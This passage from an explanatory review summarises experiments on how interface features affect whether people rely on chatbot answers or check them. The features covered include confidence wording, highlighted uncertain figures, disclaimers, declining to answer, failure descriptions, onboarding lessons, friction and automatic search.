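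Players relied on moderately confident phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics and 49.6% for law. They relied on these phrases about five percentage points less often when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded doubtful. "I'm pretty sure" may sound like a warning from an AI that normally says "I'm certain". Since players never saw an answer, the game shows how people interpret these phrases, but not whether the phrases help them spot mistakes. The difference between subjects does suggest that developers can't assume wording that works for law questions will also work for mathematics.

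### Colouring the doubtful parts

A coloured mark can cast doubt on a single figure in a reply, rather than on the whole reply as an opening phrase does. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how much people needed such help. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some people used a traditional search engine, and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, a now very old model.

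On four easy comparisons, people with the search engine and people with the AI tool both chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and those with the AI tool took about half as long. The fifth comparison included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. On that comparison, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of people with the AI tool.

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer on the last comparison, and all 27 chose the wrong car without asking again about a particular car or measurement. The 11 people who split the problem into four or more queries all received accurate figures and chose correctly. Afterwards, people rated the AI tool about as reliable as the search engine.

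In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3, an even older model. One group saw no colours, another saw measurements in red when the tool had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the rest in green. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people without colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both. On the easy comparisons, where the tool was mostly right, all three groups did about equally well.

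The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 with colours asked a useful follow-up question when the first answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was wrong. Without colours, only 2 of 19 asked one in either case.

Spatharioti and colleagues made checking unusually easy by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult comparison. The red marks therefore tended to fall on wrong figures, and asking again produced the right ones. The experiment shows that people can use accurate marks well when checking is easy, but not that real chatbots would provide such marks.

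Villavicencio and colleagues used uncertainty scores closer to what current methods produce and did not correct them for the model's overconfidence. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no scores. The rest saw scores either for the whole answer, for each argument behind it or for individual words.

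| Marks | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

Marks on words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. That would help people on average with an AI that is usually right, but it doesn't help them find its mistakes. The narrower gap for whole-answer scores could be due to chance, as could all the differences in the last column.

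Word marks may have done so little because the software bases them on the probability the model gave each word, which reflects whether another word could have come next. In an answer about Marta's tax, the model might give "due" and "payable" similar probabilities, and the software would colour a harmless word. The model could also give the wrong date a high probability, and the software would leave it unmarked. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks reassure people, perhaps because everything unmarked looks safe. The car-search tool coloured only measurements, where a different likely word usually means a different number.

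Besides level of detail, the three displays also differed in how confidence was calculated and shown. The word marks came from probabilities and appeared as shades of red, while the argument scores came from prompting the model to rate its confidence and appeared in a diagram. Some of the differences in results may therefore come from the calculation or the layout.

### When a warning replaces a check

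People who saw a score for each argument checked the AI's answers outside the chat less often. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They didn't agree with the AI any more often, but they were less confident in their own answers.

A warning can make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk. Reading an uncertainty score beside each argument resembles weighing the evidence, but the scores come from the same model as the answer. A model that has learned the wrong tax deadline may give very low uncertainty scores to every step that leads to that date. One participant who saw these scores said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

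In this experiment, however, the drop in checking may have done little harm. People with argument scores searched the web on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong, about as often as people without marks did overall, but on only 15.7% of those it got right. They seem to have mostly skipped searches they didn't need. They also got about as many questions right as people without marks. The questions were so hard that searching often didn't help. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

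Whether marks help someone catch more mistakes depends on how much they checked before. Suppose Marta used to check half of all answers, chosen at random, and now checks only the marked ones. If checking a wrong answer always reveals the mistake, she used to catch half of the mistakes, so she'll catch more only if more than half of them are marked. If 40% are marked, she'll miss more mistakes than before, although she may save a lot of time. And if she checks only half of the marked answers, about the follow-up rate in the car experiment, she'll catch no more mistakes than before, even if every mistake is marked.

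*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate design for long answers. The system lists the most doubtful points in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people each used this system on one answer and simple labels on another. The labels rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Participants had to make five checks on each answer.

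With the list, people wasted an average of 0.13 checks on error-free statements, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of the statements they checked correctly, versus 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

The list also narrowed people's attention. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence", which left them entirely dependent on the system to find errors. Another, when not in a hurry, looked for problems the system had missed, which used up some of the time it had saved.

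Features that aren't warnings can have a similar effect. Many assistants now ask a question or two before they give advice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who first answered two questions about their preferences spent less time reading the reply (55 seconds against 81) and accepted more replies unchanged:

| | Accepted correct replies | Accepted faulty replies | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
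| No questions first | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 24 |

The questions also tailored the replies to people's preferences, so some of the extra acceptance was deserved. But people were more likely to accept a reply with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than one with a mistake elsewhere (43%). For instance, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive too late. People may have taken the question as a sign that the assistant had thought that part through.

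### A disclaimer, highlighting and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with one of these changes:

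- a *disclaimer* that began "Remember to verify this information"
- red and pink *highlighting* on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an *implicit answer*, in which the advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion

The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios. In the bean task, advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and the person counted as taking it if they moved more than halfway towards it.

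| | Logic: good advice taken | Logic: bad advice refused | Beans: good advice taken | Beans: bad advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers helped people refuse bad advice. People also took less of the good advice with these designs, but that drop may be due to chance. Only the disclaimer helped people both refuse bad advice and take good advice. People took good advice 1.62 times as often as bad advice with the disclaimer, compared with 1.17 times with plain advice.

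This is surprising, because the disclaimer was the same under every answer and so couldn't indicate which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to read the argument more carefully, which helps find flaws in a logic question. But the result comes from two questions, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and is one of many comparisons. People who saw the disclaimer also didn't clearly get more questions right in the end. Bo and colleagues add that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

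None of the designs clearly helped people estimate the number of beans in a jar. Careful reading is less useful for this task because people can't count the beans hidden in the middle. With the implicit answer, people took good and bad advice equally often (45%). Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. Some may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing.

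People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had made the right choice about the advice. On the logic questions, it rose more after wrong choices than after right ones. Highlighting also led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, so a company that added it might annoy its users without improving their judgment.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot can decline to give a doubtful answer instead of marking it as doubtful. This protects people who would ignore the mark, but it also withholds some answers that would have been right.

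Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% for 60 of the answers, 70% for 20 and 30% for the other 20, and the answers in each group are correct at that rate.

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Only when at least 50% sure | 71 | 9 | 20 |
| Only when at least 80% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 |

The first cut-off excludes 6 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which is usually worthwhile. Raising it to 80% excludes another 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

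Marking the 20 least certain answers would still show people all 77 right ones. If people checked half of the marked answers, found the truth each time, and accepted the rest, they would end up with 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. If the model declined those 20 questions instead, people would have 71 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 20 unanswered questions. Looking up all 20 correctly would bring them to 91 right answers. Declining is therefore better for people who will look elsewhere, but marking may be better for people who would otherwise give up.

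Strongly worded doubt can have nearly the same effect as declining to answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, hardly anyone relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", so people would have missed most of the correct answers that began that way.

Declining to answer when confidence is low and marking doubtful answers both fail when a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, which is common. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods for measuring uncertainty are often overconfident when the model is wrong. Developers also have a reason to avoid models that decline, since most tests reward guessing. The chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining by August 2025. None of the experiments described here compared the two approaches, so it isn't clear which would serve people better in practice.

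### One kind of task or several

Researchers have tested most of these designs on only one kind of task. They tested sources and contradictions on trivia, "I'm not sure" on medical questions, and red measurements on car comparisons. Zheng and colleagues covered six everyday decisions, from earbuds to apartments, but all six involved comparing a plan with a list of requirements. Bo and colleagues used two very different tasks, and the one design that helped with the first didn't clearly help with the second.

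Researchers have tested highlighting in separate experiments on cars, logic questions, bean jars and medical questions. It clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones only in the car experiment. This may be because a wrong measurement is easy to look up again. It may also be because the car experiment was the only one where researchers arranged for the highlights to fall mostly on mistakes. Finding out whether the task or the accuracy of the highlights matters more would require testing equally accurate highlights on several tasks.

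Some designs may not suit certain tasks. For example, people can follow a link to check Brazil's population, but not to check whether a shop name is good.

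## Interface designs that tell people which tasks to trust

Marks and links on an answer may come too late for someone who has already decided to trust the chatbot with that kind of question. Other designs are meant to influence that decision by showing people where a model tends to fail, slowing them down on certain tasks, or automatically sending some questions to a search engine.

### The standing notice

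Most chatbots already carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Someone who has never heard of hallucinations may learn from it. But Marta sees the same line under both the shop names and the painkiller dose, so it gives her no reason to treat them differently.

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot gets 5% of all facts wrong, when it really gets 1% of well-known facts and 12% of obscure ones wrong. If a notice about errors raises her estimate to 8% for both kinds, she will check more of the well-known facts, which rarely need checking, and still underestimate the risk of error in the obscure ones.

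A constant notice may still make people read more carefully, as the disclaimer in the logic-question experiment seemed to. Bo and colleagues suggest showing the notice only where error rates are particularly high. People could then infer from it that the model is more likely to be wrong on that task.

### A fuller warning about health

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard notice. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and showing a conversation in which a chatbot replied inappropriately. Two of these groups read about general risks and two about risks specific to health. One group in each pair also read about how language models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities.

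Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations about health and rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot, and a search engine, for each kind of task. The table shows how much the cards changed people's preference for the chatbot over search, in standard deviations.

| Task | Conversation shown | Change in preference for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Diabetes | −0.29 |
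| Help with an impairment or condition | Arthritis | −0.30 |
| Therapeutic support | Depressive feelings | −0.25 |
| Healthy lifestyle | Eating | −0.11 |
| Emotional companionship | Loneliness | −0.07 |

Only the drops for medical questions and for help with an impairment were statistically significant. The researchers describe the drop for medical questions as the largest, though the two are about equal when measured in standard deviations. Companionship was the only task for which all five groups preferred the chatbot over search.

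The experiment can't show whether people became warier of the tasks where mistakes are common, because it includes no error rates for the five tasks and measured comfort, not what people did. The margins of error around the five changes also overlap, so the cards may have affected the tasks more similarly than they appear to in the table. Some extra caution about medical questions is probably justified, since people in the earlier UK experiment identified conditions no better with a chatbot than without one. There is no such comparison for arthritis tips or companionship.

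The cards also lowered trust in general. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 with the standard notice and 2.73 with the cards, and it was lower on every part of the questionnaire, from belief in the chatbot's competence to willingness to follow its advice. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how models work had no significant further effect (p = 0.071).

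The cards didn't make people more confident overall about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the standard notice). Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. People who did worse on a two-question test about AI had the highest trust without the cards, and the cards lowered their trust most. Only those who did better on the test became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The cards therefore seem to have made the most trusting people trust chatbots less, without giving them a rule for deciding when to use one.

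### Describing where an AI fails

A warning can also name the cases in which an AI does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call this a *behaviour description*. For example, an email program might display a warning that its spam filter wrongly flags about half of all marketing emails.

They tested the idea on 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone. A second group saw suggestions from a mock AI, which the researchers said was 90% accurate. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 20% or 40% of certain difficult ones, such as two similar woodpeckers. A third group saw the suggestions and, beside each difficult case, the AI's accuracy.

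On reviews and birds, people with the descriptions did better than people working alone. On satellite images there was little to gain, because people working alone got about 90% right. The important comparison for a designer is between an AI with descriptions and the same AI without them, and the overall difference between those two wasn't significant on any task. But each group had only about 25 people, which could easily be too few to detect a difference. The best evidence for the descriptions is that on woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse than people working alone, while those who also saw the descriptions did not.

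Telling people that an AI is probably wrong doesn't help much if they don't know what to do instead. An AI that judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake was right 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. People could have been right 80% of the time on these reviews by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, but those who saw a description of this failure did no better on them than those who didn't. Telling people to choose the opposite would have been more useful. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions tell people what to do, stay simple, and cover only failures that are common or serious.

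The descriptions also seemed to make people follow the AI more often on cases that had no description. That made sense in the experiment, because the AI was nearly always right on those cases. But no company has a complete list of a chatbot's failures, so some tasks would carry no warning because nobody had tested them. If Marta's assistant warned her about drug doses but not about her soap label, she might conclude that the claim about eczema was safe to print.

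### Teaching people the patterns

A company can also teach people the patterns beforehand, instead of showing a description beside each case. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. In a lesson, a person tries one case and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule for the case's group and how accurate people and the AI usually are on it.

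The lessons helped people who were using the AI to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. Those who had taken the lessons got 82.6% right, compared with 77.2% for those who hadn't. The lessons made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions answered with GPT-3.5 (74.4% against 75.0%). People who saw the recommendations beside each question but had no lessons scored lower (69.8%), though that drop could be due to chance.

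The exam result may have been poor because people had no better alternative to the model's answers. They got only 52.8% right alone, while GPT-3.5 got 72.9%. If a model is right half the time in a subject it is weak in and you are right 40% of the time, following it still gives you better odds, even when you know about the weakness. In ordinary use, you could look the answer up instead.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore used the same descriptions but changed the test. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question, without making them answer it. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the AI would fail.

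This is encouraging but weak evidence about the general public. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the researchers recruited after many online workers in a pilot misunderstood the instructions or gave nonsensical reasons. They also saw the same questions before and after the lessons, and the study had no untaught group for comparison.

The lessons also made predictions worse on some subjects:

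| Subject | Correct predictions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues think people applied some descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. Any rule in words can cause this problem. Someone who learns that a chatbot is "bad at statistics" still has to decide whether that includes a question about the chance of rain at a wedding.

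There is less evidence for broader training in AI use. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that short videos could change which mental capacities people attributed to language models, but had no simple effect on whether people followed a model's factual answers. A course might work better if people guessed where a chatbot would fail and then saw whether they were right, since feedback of that kind improved people's choices in the reminder experiment. These studies did not test whether any such course changes what people check months later.

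### Slowing people down on some tasks

*Friction* is a deliberate obstacle, such as an extra click, that gives people a moment to reconsider. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) added friction only on selected topics. They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, with a button that revealed a language model's answer.

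People in one group first took a short quiz. If they beat the model's usual score on a topic, then whenever they asked for its answer on that topic, they saw a second button to confirm the request, along with a comparison of their estimated accuracy and the model's. People in this group looked at the model's answers less often than the others, with no significant change in their accuracy.

But they also looked less often on biology, where nobody had done well enough on the quiz to see the second button. They may have heard that the model was weak at mathematics and assumed it was weak at everything, as people did in the trivia experiment when paired with a weak AI. A warning about one task can therefore make people avoid using the model for another task that it does well.

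The comparison was also rough, because the quiz had only five questions per topic. A person who can answer 60% of such questions has a 34% chance of getting at least four of the five right. If the model can answer 70%, the button would then wrongly show that person as better than the model.

Collins and colleagues chose topics by comparing the person's skill with the model's, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when friction depends on how much harm a mistake could do. It does suggest that a small obstacle can change how often people ask for an answer.

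In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six kinds of friction, ranging from a 20-word minimum for each request to a reply that stayed blurred unless the user held down four keys. All six made the work slower and more demanding, though people also felt that the text was more their own. Some of the effort went into dealing with the obstacle rather than thinking about the reply.

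The wording of prompts meant to make people think critically about an AI's plan also affects how often they miss errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people missed errors most often with a prompt called "WhatIf" and least often with one called "Assumptions".

### Switching to search automatically

A chatbot could also search the web whenever it receives a factual question. This would help people who have a good rule for when to trust it but don't follow the rule. If Marta asks for a filing deadline late at night, the chatbot could find it on the tax office's website even if she forgets her rule about dates.

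The benefit depends on how well the assistant recognises questions about obscure facts. Suppose it gets 12% of them wrong without searching and 4% wrong with a search. If it recognises 80% of them and searches for those, its overall error rate on obscure facts falls to 5.6%. Marta would still need to know whether it had searched for a particular answer, because the unsearched ones would still be wrong 12% of the time.

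Sorting by type of request would also miss the facts in a marathon plan or on a soap label. To catch them, the assistant would have to look for checkable claims in its own answer as well as questions in the user's request. Developers can measure whether this reduces errors, but none of the experiments described here tests whether it also helps people decide which answers to check.

### One assistant, two requests

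Suppose Marta's assistant uses these findings when she asks for ten shop names and, later, for her son's painkiller dose.

The assistant should show all ten names immediately, without a warning or an extra step. She can reject a bad name in seconds, and Chen and Gero found that every kind of friction they tried added time and effort. When she says she has chosen one, the assistant should suggest searching the trademark register before she orders a sign, because a mistake matters more at that stage and chatbots tend to give many people similar ideas. The effect of this suggestion is untested.

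The dose calls for more:

| What the assistant shows | Evidence for it | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the medicine's strength, if she hasn't given it | People often left out symptoms when they consulted chatbots | Whether the question makes parents trust the answer too much |
| The dosing passage from the official leaflet, beside the answer | Links helped people reject wrong answers to trivia questions, but most people never opened one | Whether people compare the passage with the answer |
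| "Check the dose on the leaflet in the box" | Health-specific warnings lowered trust more than general ones, and a good warning tells people what to do | Whether parents then read the leaflet |

Asking about the drug's strength could make people more likely to accept a faulty reply. In the experiment on everyday purchases, people who had answered two questions first accepted more replies, including faulty ones. The assistant should still ask, because the same number of millilitres can contain different amounts of the drug, but it should keep the reminder about the leaflet.

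The interface probably shouldn't hide the dose behind an extra click. The extra click did no clear harm in a quiz, where people could fall back on knowledge they had demonstrated, but a worried parent who gives up at the second button might guess the dose.

None of these findings comes from parents looking up a real dose, so the complete design is a reasonable guess. Testing it would mean recording whether parents open the leaflet and whether they notice when the assistant's dose is wrong.

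### Recognising the task and its stakes

An assistant can adjust its warnings only if it can tell what is at stake. A question about the maximum dose of paracetamol could come from a parent, a pharmacy student or someone in danger of harming themselves. The choice of a shop name matters more once Marta orders the sign, and she may not tell the assistant when she does.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used a language model to sort 250,000 conversations by stakes. A study of averages can tolerate some mislabelled conversations, but if an assistant mislabels a parent's question about a dose, the parent gets no warning. The assistant also has to judge the stakes when the request arrives, before later messages make its purpose clearer.

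Even an accurate assistant will show many unnecessary warnings if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the assistant recognises 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would show 590 warnings, and only 95 of them, about 16%, would be for dangerous requests. People would soon ignore the warnings, much as they ignore the standing notice.

### Keeping the warnings up to date

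A description of where a model fails also has to match the model someone is using. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics topics on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. They found five such topics for GPT-3.5, seven for Claude 3 Sonnet and one for GPT-4o. A lesson about one model could therefore mislead someone who uses another, or whose model is updated automatically.

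The weaknesses of better models may also be harder to describe. The five weak topics accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors, but GPT-4o's one weak topic accounted for only 11.2% of its errors. Someone who avoided that topic would still encounter nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors. This is one reason some researchers want developers to make failures more predictable, not just rarer.

Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each new model. That requires testing each model on the tasks people use it for, and users have to notice what has changed.

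However, a company can give some advice without knowing a model's latest error rate. Marta should check a painkiller dose, and shouldn't spend two minutes researching every shop name on a list, almost whichever model she uses. Whether she should check the tax date depends more on the error rate, because a more accurate model could make the check a waste of time. Up-to-date error rates are most useful for in-between cases like this, where a mistake is serious enough to matter and a check takes long enough to be a nuisance.
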